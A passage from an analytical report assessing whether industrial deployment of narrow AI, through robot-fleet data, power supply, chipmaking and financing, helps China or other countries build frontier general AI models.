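| RECAP, which learns from rated attempts | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| New method, older data only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| New method after four hours of robot work | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the industrial argument because they isolate the effect of the robots' new experience. That experience raised the average score by 0.07 and the score on long tasks by 0.12. Most of the improvement over plain copying came from better use of older data. The score on long tasks gives credit for completed steps and half marks for small imperfections, so 0.91 does not mean that the robots successfully made 91 percent of the drinks.

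Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI used up to 96 robots and less human help. Their robots arranged flowers, folded T-shirts, handled a phone and its charger, assembled stools and packaged phones. Human demonstrations and corrections first brought the average success rate to 81.0 percent. After that, people only reset the objects and judged whether each attempt had succeeded, while the robots supplied all the movements for further training.

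When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments and gave those moments more weight in training. For example, if a robot often dropped a charger while passing it from one gripper to the other, training would give more weight to successful transfers.

Average success rose to 97.3 percent in tests on two robots that had not contributed data. This was 11.5 percentage points higher than RECAP, 12.3 points higher than a method that learned on a single robot, and 16.7 points higher than people operating the same robots by remote control. The last comparison suggests that the robots did more than copy the people who taught them.

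Fleet size made a clear difference in phone packaging, a ten-step job that takes two to three minutes. The success rate started at 79.2 percent. It fell after training with eight robots, but rose to 86.7 percent with 16 and 98.3 percent with 96. Each robot had the same amount of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment therefore does not show whether 16 robots could match 96 by working six times as long.

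Both were experiments, although the first used the word "deploying" and had shop-like tasks. Wang and colleagues gave each method the same four hours and had trained evaluators score the long tasks. Yu and colleagues kept their robots at a single collection site and trained a separate policy for each task. A working factory would be less convenient, because managers want finished products and may not pay someone to judge every attempt. But factories often inspect their products anyway, and the results could serve as labels.

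The two studies support the claim that robots can improve through use, but they also show that this can take little data. The 96-robot run lasted less than one working day and produced about 660 robot-hours. A company in any industrial country could assemble a fleet that size. Robots' own experience seems most useful for making an existing skill reliable, whereas the broad skill came from demonstrations and earlier training.

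### How precision raises the need for data

Even a 98.3 percent success rate is low for a factory. A line that packed 10,000 phones a day would fail 170 times a day. Many factory jobs also require more exact movements than packing a box. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) measured how quickly the need for data grows as the required precision increases.

In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm pushed a square peg into a square hole. The researchers changed the clearance between peg and hole, and trained policies on different numbers of demonstrations. The number needed for a given success rate followed this formula:

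log₂ N = m / (P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations and P is the clearance in millimetres. The constants m and n depend on the task and the target success rate. The limit c is the smallest clearance that the system can approach however much data it has, which was 2.35 mm in this case. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows quickly, and N grows faster still because it is an exponential of that fraction. The researchers' fitted values give the following estimates:

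| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

The largest numbers are extrapolations far beyond the experiments, which used training sets of around 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. If these numbers are even roughly right, robots at work would have a large advantage in precise tasks. A person giving one demonstration a minute would need more than 470,000 hours to reach 29 million demonstrations, while a thousand robots each inserting 500 pegs a day would reach that number in about two months.

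However, collecting more data may be the wrong solution. Xu and colleagues found that adding a camera to the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations lowered the limit c. If c fell by 1 mm and the other constants stayed the same, the number of demonstrations needed for a 4 mm clearance would drop from 29 million to about 310,000. Conventional control methods can also achieve high precision without training data, by using an exact model of the robot and its surroundings. A country may therefore gain more from good sensors and experienced automation engineers than from its robots' records.

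### Whether a country with few robots can catch up

A country that lacks factory robots can still pay people to produce recordings. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the American company Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year on paying people to film themselves doing chores. If all the money went on wages of $10 an hour, it would buy 100 million hours of recordings, or more than 11,000 years, which is about a ninth of Goldberg's gap. The actual number of hours will be smaller, since equipment, checking and computing also cost money, but the gap is within reach of large investors.

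Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56 percent of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 percent for a version trained without the data on human behaviour. These early results are promising, but they are the company's own, and a robot that fails almost half the time is not ready to sell for housework. The improvement did not require many robots already working in homes.

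Developers can start more cheaply with public data. Alibaba's researchers assembled about 38,100 hours of data for their robot model from open robot datasets and first-person human video, without collecting any of their own. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) concludes that getting enough data may be easier than people assume, provided that developers convert the sources into a common form. Without this step, more data did not reliably improve the model.

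The public data did not close the whole gap. On RoboCasa365, a simulated test of kitchen tasks, Xiaomi's researchers report an average success rate of 57.4 percent for their model and 35.9 percent for Alibaba's. On combinations of tasks absent from training, the figures were 32.1 and 14.9 percent. The models also differ in design, so private data may not explain the entire gap. A latecomer could still expect to start some way behind and then pay for its own recordings.

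It would need some robots for the final stage of training, but not many. Fifty robots working eight hours a day could produce Xiaomi's 7,200 hours in 18 days, and the shared stage of *EgoScale* used only four hours of robot data. Data from one robot can also help another. In *GE-Act 2.0*, a robot with 1.2 hours of its own data on flipping objects succeeded in 20 percent of attempts after the model had trained on 30,000 hours of mostly other data, though that rate is still very low.

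Simulation is the weakest of the substitutes for handling objects, for the reasons Goldberg gives. It still lets developers test thousands of attempts cheaply before they use a real robot.

Investment has not yet ended the shortage of data for robots. Investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots in the first eleven months of 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*), but the founders of Dexory, which makes warehouse robots, told Lichtenberg that a lack of data still keeps physical AI far behind digital AI. Xiaomi's decision to record people by hand suggests that the shortage also affects countries with many factory robots.

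Premise 4 is weak for broad skills, because a rival can buy recordings of people and add a modest amount of robot data. It is stronger for reliability in a particular job, because a company with thousands of robots at customers' sites will see rare failures that do not appear in recordings of household chores. A rival may have to sell its own robots before it sees those failures. Only companies whose robots do varied work and send back records of it have this advantage, and a national count of robots does not measure it.

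### From better robots to better reasoning

Robot data would give a lead in building AGI only if they also improved reasoning about things other than robots. Mu-ming Poo and some other Chinese scientists expect this because they believe intelligence has to develop through contact with the physical world. A reasonable argument for the idea is that robots can experiment. Instead of only reading that tall cups tip over easily, a robot can push a cup, see what happens, and try again with a lower push or a fuller cup. By changing one thing at a time, it could learn about causes, which the pump's sensor readings alone could not reveal.

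Shanghai AI Laboratory goes further and makes embodiment part of the goal. Its monograph *Physical AI* (2026) describes a path from narrow automation to "physical artificial general intelligence", in systems that perceive, model and act on the world through continuous feedback. The remaining challenges it lists include acquiring physical knowledge through intervention as well as observation.

Language models became very good at mathematics and programming by learning mostly from text, code and images, which is evidence against the view that general reasoning needs a body. They may still have gaps in their understanding of physical objects, but they can do a great deal of cognitive work without having handled any.

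*Teach and Grow* provides evidence that robots can gain ability from general models. Nie and colleagues connected OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra to a robot without changing the model's weights. The model analyzed a few successful demonstrations, divided each task into steps and described what each step should achieve. It then used software tools to locate objects and plan movements, and checked the result before continuing. The system succeeded in 99.9 percent of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and in 92.4 percent on a harder version with altered scenes.

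Separate tools handled the exact movements and contact with objects, so the experiment does not show that a language model can manipulate objects skilfully. When the model controlled the robot without any demonstrations, it could complete some tasks, but not reliably. Still, it did much of the planning that other developers try to teach with robot data.

Robot developers generally try to keep robot training from eroding a general model's abilities, rather than expecting it to improve them. Xiaomi mixed one part ordinary image and text data with nine parts gripper recordings to preserve what Qwen3-VL had already learned. Zheng and colleagues froze the language part of their model when they added the matched human and robot data, and Wang and colleagues froze theirs while the robot fleet was learning, so neither language part learned anything from those stages.

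Robot data might still improve general reasoning despite these precautions. A fair test would be to train two copies of a large general model, one with robot data and one with the same amount of extra text and video, and compare them on problems unrelated to robotics. Nobody appears to have published such a test with a frontier model, so the claim that robots offer a route to better general reasoning has little direct support for now.

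The answer also depends on the definition of AGI. A system could match people at nearly all cognitive work and still be unable to fold a shirt, but it would not be physical AGI in the Shanghai laboratory's sense. Physical AGI probably requires robot data. But the country that collects this data first may not keep its lead, because a better general model could learn the same physical skills from fewer demonstrations.

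## Electricity, chips and data centres

Premises 2 and 3 are easier to accept for physical infrastructure than for data. Power stations, chip factories and data centres stay useful for years, and developers of general models clearly need them, whereas robot data can lose their value when someone finds a better way to train robots. It is harder to show that narrow AI created this infrastructure, because most of it would exist anyway.

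### Power from state planning

China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, nearly a third of the world's total, according to CSIS. Akimitsu (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that the United States generated 4,430 terawatt-hours in 2025, only 423 more than in 2020. China connected 429 gigawatts of new capacity to its grid in 2024, about ten times the American figure, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83 percent of it, and over a year they produce far less than their rated maximum. But China's 54 gigawatts of new coal and gas plants alone exceeded all the capacity the United States added.

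Most Chinese coal plants run well under half the time, which leaves plenty of steady power for data centres. Rhodium Group calculates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres fitted with American hardware, more than double the capacity it projects for the United States. Huawei's leading AI system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing power, so with Chinese hardware the same electricity would support the equivalent of only about 110 gigawatts of data centres fitted with American hardware. Rhodium Group considers even that enough to match total American compute, provided China can get the chips.

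This surplus comes from state planning and decades of industrial growth, not from narrow AI. China's state-owned grid companies plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) between 2026 and 2030, 40 percent more than in the previous five years, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

Some Chinese data centres also pay less for electricity because local governments subsidise it. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to 50 percent. Even at half price, a data centre full of Huawei systems pays 25 percent more for electricity per calculation than an Nvidia data centre paying full price, because it uses 2.5 times as much energy.

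In the United States, the main difficulty is connecting to the grid. Akimitsu puts the typical wait for a new power plant to join the grid at about five years, up from less than two in 2008, and about 2,600 gigawatts of projects are in the queue. A new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the country has enough electricity but cannot get it to where data centres need it. Chinese developers, by contrast, routinely finish 100-megawatt data centres in under 12 months, according to Everlyn and colleagues. After touring China's AI hubs, Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, wrote on X that people there "treated energy availability as a given" (Fortune, 2025).

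### Capacity that AI can free

AI can add to the power supply by letting existing lines carry more current when the weather cools them, a technique called dynamic line rating. A line sags when it gets hot, so the largest safe current depends on how fast the line loses heat:

I = √((Q_c + Q_r − Q_s) / R)

I is the current and R is the resistance of each metre of line. Q_c is the heat the air carries away from each metre, Q_r is the heat the line radiates, and Q_s is the heat it absorbs from the sun. If a line has a resistance of 0.00007 ohms per metre and can lose a net 60 watts per metre on a hot, still day, it can carry about 930 amperes. If a breeze raises the net heat loss to 90 watts per metre, the limit rises to about 1,130 amperes, and the line can carry 22 percent more power at the same voltage.

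Sensors can measure a power line's present temperature, but grid operators decide hours ahead which power stations to run. They therefore need a forecast of the wind along the whole line, which AI can provide.

Better forecasts of demand and renewable output also free up capacity. If operators keep 10 gigawatts in reserve to cover forecasting errors, and a new model cuts those errors by a fifth, they may be able to release up to 2 gigawatts.

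A data centre that postpones some of its work during the grid's 50 busiest hours of the year can use the grid's spare capacity in the other 8,710. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Sun Tianyin, the founder of Ruiyi Digital Technology, similarly recommends that operators in China move computing tasks to times and places where renewable power is plentiful. Shifting work this way suits training, which can pause, better than chatbots, whose users expect immediate answers.

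IEA staff point out in RiEnergia that the agency's estimate of spare line capacity, up to 175 gigawatts, may exceed the growth in data centres' power needs to 2030. But the lines still need power stations to supply them, and the spare capacity may be far from any planned data centre.

Power companies have also been slow to adopt dynamic line rating. *Grid operators using AI applications by category, 2024*, which draws on an IEA survey, reports that many East Asian grid operators had not yet introduced it, while several European ones had. Only one of the Asian operators surveyed used AI for it.

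Narrow AI creates extra capacity on power lines, but this gives China little advantage over the United States. The extra capacity helps most where the grid is congested, and China has the larger power surplus. American grid operators can also buy the same sensors and software, so premise 4 fails here.

### Whether power limits American AI

In *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 刘 (2026) argues that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on American AI. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to need 97 gigawatts by 2028, and to be 33 gigawatts short even after they install their own gas generators, fuel cells and nuclear plants. Elon Musk has called power the main bottleneck, and Anthropic lists access to power as a business risk in its share prospectus.

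Epoch AI has become less worried about power shortages. In April 2025, it estimated that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. It thought developers could probably get the chips and the money but might run short of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By December, Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) called the argument that China wins by default because of its power supply "overstated".

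Epoch AI's earlier figures help show why. Supplying 9 gigawatts nonstop costs about $6.3 billion a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays. Over five years that comes to $32 billion, or about 14 percent of the combined cost of the supercomputer and its electricity. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the combined cost by only about 14 percent.

Akimitsu argues that when an input is a small share of a product's cost, a higher price does little harm, and the danger is being unable to get the input at all. Akimitsu is writing about minerals, but the rule also fits electricity. For American developers, a long wait for power costs much more than a high price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that each quarter's delay to a 1-gigawatt data centre costs about $10 billion in revenue. Electricity for such a data centre costs about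 $700 million a year. If a fifth of the lost revenue would have been profit, opening a quarter sooner would cover the extra cost of paying double for electricity for almost three years. Huang sells chips for these data centres, so his estimate may be high, but even half of it would justify paying a lot to open sooner.

American companies are supplying data centres directly from generators instead of waiting for the grid. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft has signed contracts this year for more than 5 gigawatts of this equipment. Google is installing 930 megawatts of gas turbines at one campus. In Mississippi, xAI has set up eight generators made from old aircraft engines. An analyst at Rystad Energy told 刘 that the priority is to get power quickly, whatever the cost or efficiency.

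Data centres need permits and spare generating capacity as well as money. In New Mexico, regulators held up permits for a gas pipeline to a large data centre, and Oracle warned the developer that it would delay payment if the project missed its 2028 start date. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* finds that planned American power plants appear sufficient, but data centres may take nearly half of the new capacity, leaving little margin if electric cars or factories need more electricity than expected.

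Power shortages will probably slow American AI, but they would have to be much worse to give China the lead. If Morgan Stanley is right, 64 of the 97 gigawatts will still have power in 2028. Everlyn and colleagues count just over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China, plus about 20 gigawatts scheduled for completion, some of it after 2028. These totals include both ordinary and AI data centres, and China's data centres are harder to fill with advanced chips.

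### How AI improves chips

Narrow AI contributes most directly to compute through chip design and production. Designers use it to arrange large blocks of memory and circuitry in a small area with short wires between them, because long wires slow the chip and use more energy. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system trained to place the blocks one at a time and rewarded for compact layouts. In under six hours, it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers, who could take months. Google later reported that the system's layouts for Trillium, an AI chip from 2024, had wires 6.2 percent shorter than those in its engineers' layouts.

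Shortening a chip's wires by 6.2 percent does not make the chip 6.2 percent faster, and other researchers dispute how much the method helps. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that an older optimisation method generally did better than Google's system. Google's researchers replied that the system in this comparison had not first been trained on other chips.

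AI can also speed up the calculation of masks, the patterned plates used to project a circuit onto silicon. Light spreads as it passes through very fine patterns, so a mask that looked exactly like the circuit would print the wrong shapes. Engineers therefore distort the mask, then repeatedly simulate the result and correct it. Nvidia reported in 2024 that a generative model could produce a nearly correct mask for conventional software to finish, which doubled the speed of the process. Moving the calculation to Nvidia's own processors had already made it 40 to 60 times faster, so most of the improvement came from better hardware.

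In the factory, inspection models look for defects on silicon wafers, much as they look for scratches on metal parts. Chipmakers keep their yields secret, so there is little independent evidence of how much AI has raised them. A simple formula shows what a gain would be worth. If defects fall at random and any defect ruins a chip, the share of good chips is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. A large AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 percent of chips work. Cutting defects by a tenth raises this to 49 percent, or 8 percent more good chips. At 0.2 defects, only 20 percent work, and the same cut yields 17 percent more. Real chips often have spare circuits that allow them to work despite a defect, so actual yields are higher and the gains smaller.

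A Chinese factory with low yields could therefore gain proportionally more from AI inspection than a leading factory in Taiwan. But the most useful records for training inspection models come from making advanced chips, and Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced processor chips, according to Akimitsu. So the feedback loop between deployment and data in chipmaking should favour Taiwan. American AI developers benefit by buying the chips, without owning the factories.

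### Why China still lacks advanced chips

China has the world's largest manufacturing base, but advanced chips depend on a few specialised suppliers, nearly all outside China. Akimitsu measures how concentrated each step in the supply chain is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000 (100²), and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US regulators consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

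| Step or material | Largest supplier | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Gallium | China, 99% | 9,804 |

Lithography machines print circuits with light. Without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several exposures, and every extra exposure can introduce errors. If each one ruined 1 percent of the chips, 20 of them would ruin 18 percent. Rhodium Group reports that SMIC cannot move beyond its 7-nanometre process without losing many more chips, while TSMC and Samsung are moving most of their capacity to 2 nanometres and below. TSMC's capacity in processes finer than 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of SMIC and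 Huawei.

High-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI processor with data fast enough to keep it busy, may be a tighter limit. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85 percent of the market, and the American company Micron has the rest. The United States bans sales of this memory to China. ChangXin Memory Technologies planned to begin mass production of its own version in 2026, but Rhodium Group considers this unproven. Chinese companies also have to develop their own packaging, the step that joins the memory and the processor.

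Experience with simpler chips gives limited help in making frontier AI chips. Learning by doing mostly improves the product a factory already makes, so a company can make motor controllers in very large numbers without learning to make a frontier AI chip. China made 40 percent of the world's older types of chip in 2025, up from about 17 percent in 2015, because its car and electronics factories buy so many of them. These chips could still help China to use advanced AI in robots, since a humanoid robot may contain about 1,000 of them.

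China's manufacturing gives it some power over its rivals. It produces 99 percent of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal needed for some chips, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States. Akimitsu finds that such concentration comes more from refining capacity than from geology, since gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores. Other countries could therefore build refineries, though that takes time. Narrow AI had no evident part in creating this advantage.

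Export controls restrict both the chips China can buy and the machines it can use to make them. Foreign companies still account for about three quarters of chipmaking equipment sales in China, although local suppliers' sales are growing by 36 percent a year. In mid-2026 the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would press countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories. Without servicing, those machines would eventually fail.

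Estimates of China's AI chip output vary widely. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) puts SMIC's capacity at about 2.6 million AI chips a year and demand for domestic AI chips at more than 4.2 million. Rhodium Group's projections of Huawei's output in 2027 range from 1.2 million chips to more than 6 million, depending on yields and how much capacity goes to AI instead of smartphones. Even the highest projection counts only processors, which also need memory. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its faster Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

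Chinese companies make up for part of the shortfall by renting computing power abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect the companies' overseas data-centre leases to approach 4 gigawatts by 2029, not counting the hundreds of thousands of processors they rent from Western cloud companies. The US government is considering limits on this access too.

### Why factory computers do not add up to a training cluster

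Export controls probably do little to slow the use of small AI models in factories, as Luong argues, because those models run on modest computers. But for the same reason, a factory that installs them does not acquire hardware that can train a frontier model.

Factory computers would exchange data too slowly to train a large AI model together, even if they had enough combined processing power. If a million factories each had a computer that performs 100 trillion operations a second, together they would need about 58 days to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations that trained Grok 4. But during training, the computers adjust the same model repeatedly and have to combine their results after each adjustment. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of adjustments is 2 terabytes. A factory with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection would need about four and a half hours to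 send it, so 100,000 rounds would take about 50 years. The model also would not fit in an ordinary factory computer's memory.

Training clusters avoid this problem by putting thousands of chips close together with very fast links. Developers can also divide training between distant sites by compressing the adjustments or exchanging them less often. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a study of a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. But each of those sites would be a huge data centre, and Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they divide training between distant ones.

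### China's half-empty data centres

China has also built large data centres that stand partly idle. Reuters reported in July 2025 that four sources put their use at around 20 to 30 percent (Malay Mail, 2025). Luong repeats the figure for Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, regions that offered cheap electricity. Newer figures are only slightly higher. 赛格大道 cites an estimate of about 30 percent for the country's AI computing centres, of which more than 500 were in use by June 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology calculates that customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025, or 37 percent.

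Most of these centres came from a state building programme. In 2022 the government began to move computing to western regions with cheap energy. Local officials had reason to build because their superiors judged them by investment and the number of racks. State spending on such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Developers often built without customers, in places too remote for services that need fast responses. Over 100 projects were cancelled in the 18 months before the Reuters report, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

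The idle capacity would be very valuable if China could use it as one machine. Official figures put the country's AI computing power at 2.45 million petaflops, where one petaflop is 10^15 operations a second. If 70 percent of that was idle, the idle part could in theory have done the arithmetic for Grok 4 in about three and a half days. But it is scattered over hundreds of sites with different chips, some from Nvidia and some from Huawei, and software written for one kind often does not run well on another. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes the idle capacity to incompatible software and poor scheduling, and also reports a shortage of advanced computing. Alibaba's chief executive says that almost no cards in its cloud servers are idle.

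China does have some large clusters, 42 at the end of 2025 by the official count in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). One that opened in Zhengzhou in 2026 has 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips in a single facility. According to Li's *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (2026), this cluster could meet 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for AI output if it were used for nothing else.

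Deploying AI in factories is more likely to increase the computing power available for training general models if the factories rent from large data centres than if they use their own computers. Rhodium Group points out that AI agents which carry out long, complicated tasks need large data centres, so factories that adopt them will have to rent computing power. Their payments could help to finance clusters that also train general models. But while advanced chips remain scarce, Chinese labs cannot train models on the chips that are running factories' agents.

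## What firms and countries strong in narrow AI built next

Training general models takes money for a computing cluster and people who can run it. If deploying narrow AI in industry supplies either, some of the companies and countries that did so early should have gone on to build general models. A few did, but mostly with money, chips and staff from outside industry.

### Where the money comes from

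Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investment in 2026, most of it for data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their forecasts as of October: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. From July to September, the four spent more than $210 billion. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, so not all of the money goes to AI.

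Estimates for China vary more. For 2025, Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of less than $40 billion for five cloud and AI companies and a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for the whole country. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, from September 2026, covers a wider set of companies, including Huawei and the state telecoms operators. It forecasts that their spending on AI infrastructure will rise by 103 percent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), which implies about $68 billion in 2025. The four American companies spent at least $350 billion in 2025, between 3.6 and nearly 9 times as much as Chinese companies, depending on the estimate. For 2026, Rhodium Group puts Chinese investment at 15 to 20 percent of the American level.

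These forecasts can go out of date within months. Bloomberg Intelligence had expected Chinese spending to stay flat in 2026. In May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported that TikTok's owner was increasing its budget. Rhodium Group now expects ByteDance to contribute more than any other company to this year's growth.

Little of this money comes from factories. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu pay for AI largely with profits from online shopping, games and advertising, and Rhodium Group warns that those profits depend on Chinese households, whose spending is growing more slowly. Together, the three companies' operations brought in 170 billion yuan more than their capital spending in 2025, but 16 billion yuan less than it in the first half of 2026. At five large American companies, this surplus also shrank, from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the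 first half of 2026, and the companies raised $163 billion in debt in those six months.

Narrow AI earns part of the money by choosing which advertisements and products people see. The investment bank Jefferies notes that Chinese internet companies can recover their spending on AI through more clicks on advertisements, better shopping recommendations and cloud sales. Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertising targeted by such systems. Their example supports the idea that narrow AI can pay for general AI, but these companies earned the money from consumers, not from factories or power systems.

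Private investors widen the gap between the United States and China. In 2025 they put $285.9 billion into American AI and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). CSIS argues that China's industrial policy makes it harder for companies to raise money, because subsidies draw many firms into the same industry, where competition reduces their profits, and investors cannot tell how long the support will last. Total profits in the electric car industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. In January 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla alone. The policies that spread automation through Chinese industry may therefore make it harder to pay for frontier models.

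The Chinese state could make up some of the difference. It has created a $138 billion venture capital fund with embodied AI as a main target (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). But Rhodium Group expects state money to keep going mainly to chips rather than to frontier labs.

### Laboratory losses and industrial profits

Even very profitable industrial companies earn little compared with what frontier labs spend.

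| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $10 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion, before share-based pay |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |
| Siemens, industrial business | Year to September 2026 | About €82 billion | Profit of €13.3 billion |
| Fanuc, robot maker | Year to March 2025 | ¥797 billion | Profit of ¥159 billion (about $1 billion) |

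OpenAI's adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter, though its revenue grew faster (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that pay, the loss was $13.5 billion.

Siemens is one of the largest suppliers of factory automation. EconoTimes' *Siemens Posts Record Industrial Profit, Sees 9% to 11% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company's industrial business had its most profitable year ever. That year's profit was about $15 billion at $1.15 to the euro, and OpenAI lost nearly as much in three months. Siemens also makes trains, electrical equipment and medical scanners, and it doesn't report how much of its profit comes from AI.

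Companies that specialise in robots are smaller still. The Swiss company ABB has one of the world's largest robotics divisions. In October 2025, it agreed to sell the division to the Japanese investor SoftBank for about $5.4 billion, no more than half of OpenAI's adjusted loss in one quarter.

Not every frontier lab loses money on that scale. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. It then returned to a loss, which it attributes mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts, and also to $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Excluding the donation charges and share-based pay, it made a profit. An industrial company that wanted to compete would still have to match Anthropic's spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing, which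 is almost 60 times Siemens's record annual industrial profit.

Siemens's orders for electrical and building equipment rose by 40 percent in the latest quarter, partly because of large contracts for data centres. Some money is therefore flowing from general AI to an industrial company, the opposite of the direction expected under the industrial argument.

### Companies that moved into general AI

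DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that narrow AI helped pay for. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had cofounded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to choose trades. High-Flyer built its own computing clusters. The second had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors, which the fund bought before the United States restricted sales of such chips to China in October 2022. When Liang started DeepSeek in 2023, the fund could provide cash, chips and engineers who knew how to run a cluster.

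Those engineers were probably as useful as the chips. The paper *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) reports that the second cluster nearly matched the performance of Nvidia's own standard system at about half the cost. But nothing suggests that the fund's trading data helped. DeepSeek's models learned from text and code, and share prices would have taught them little about writing software.

High-Flyer's narrow-AI business made enough money to start a frontier lab, but not enough to keep it at the frontier two years later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 processors, and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the chips themselves. By November 2026, Stan was quoting Liang as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

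Meituan, which delivers meals and groceries in China, is a closer example of industrial AI because it runs a logistics network. Its dispatch software estimates when each meal will be ready, chooses a courier and plans a route, much as warehouse software assigns and routes robots. In September 2025, Meituan released LongCat-Flash, an open general model with 560 billion parameters.

Meituan had the cash to train such a model, but it bought part of the expertise. In 2023 it paid about 2 billion yuan for Light Year, a general-AI start-up that one of Meituan's cofounders had set up a few months earlier. Meituan trained the new model on more than 20 trillion tokens, with a growing share of science, mathematics and code. Delivery records could have supplied only a small part of that data, and would have helped little with most of what the model learned.

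Meituan's experience in delivery was more useful for testing. Its researchers built VitaBench, a set of tasks in which an AI agent orders food, books restaurants and plans trips using 66 software tools. The best models completed only about 30 percent of the tasks that combined several services. A company that knows what its customers ask for can write realistic tests, and perhaps realistic training tasks, without feeding its raw records to a general model. But the business that pays for this work can lose money quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, a price war in food delivery left Meituan with a net loss of 18.6 billion yuan.

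MiniMax was founded by people who had worked in narrow AI, but it didn't get money or data from that work. Yan Junjie, a former vice-president of the face-recognition company SenseTime, started it in 2021 with other former SenseTime staff. They knew how to train large neural networks, and outside investors paid for the computing. MiniMax later listed in Hong Kong and raised $619 million, according to Luong.

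This is good evidence that experience with narrow AI can help people build general models. But SenseTime lost these people. A country keeps the benefit only if its engineers stay, and many AI researchers can find work abroad.

Preferred Networks, a Japanese company, is a closer test because its early work was in industry. Fanuc and Toyota invested in it, and it used machine learning to help robots pick up jumbled parts and to predict machine faults. It also designed its own AI chip and later trained general language models called PLaMo, which do particularly well in Japanese. Its models have not reached the frontier, even though it had industrial partners, skilled staff and its own computing hardware.

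| Company | Cash | Chips | Staff | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From a hedge fund | About 10,000 from the fund | Cluster engineers from the fund | No known use of trading data |
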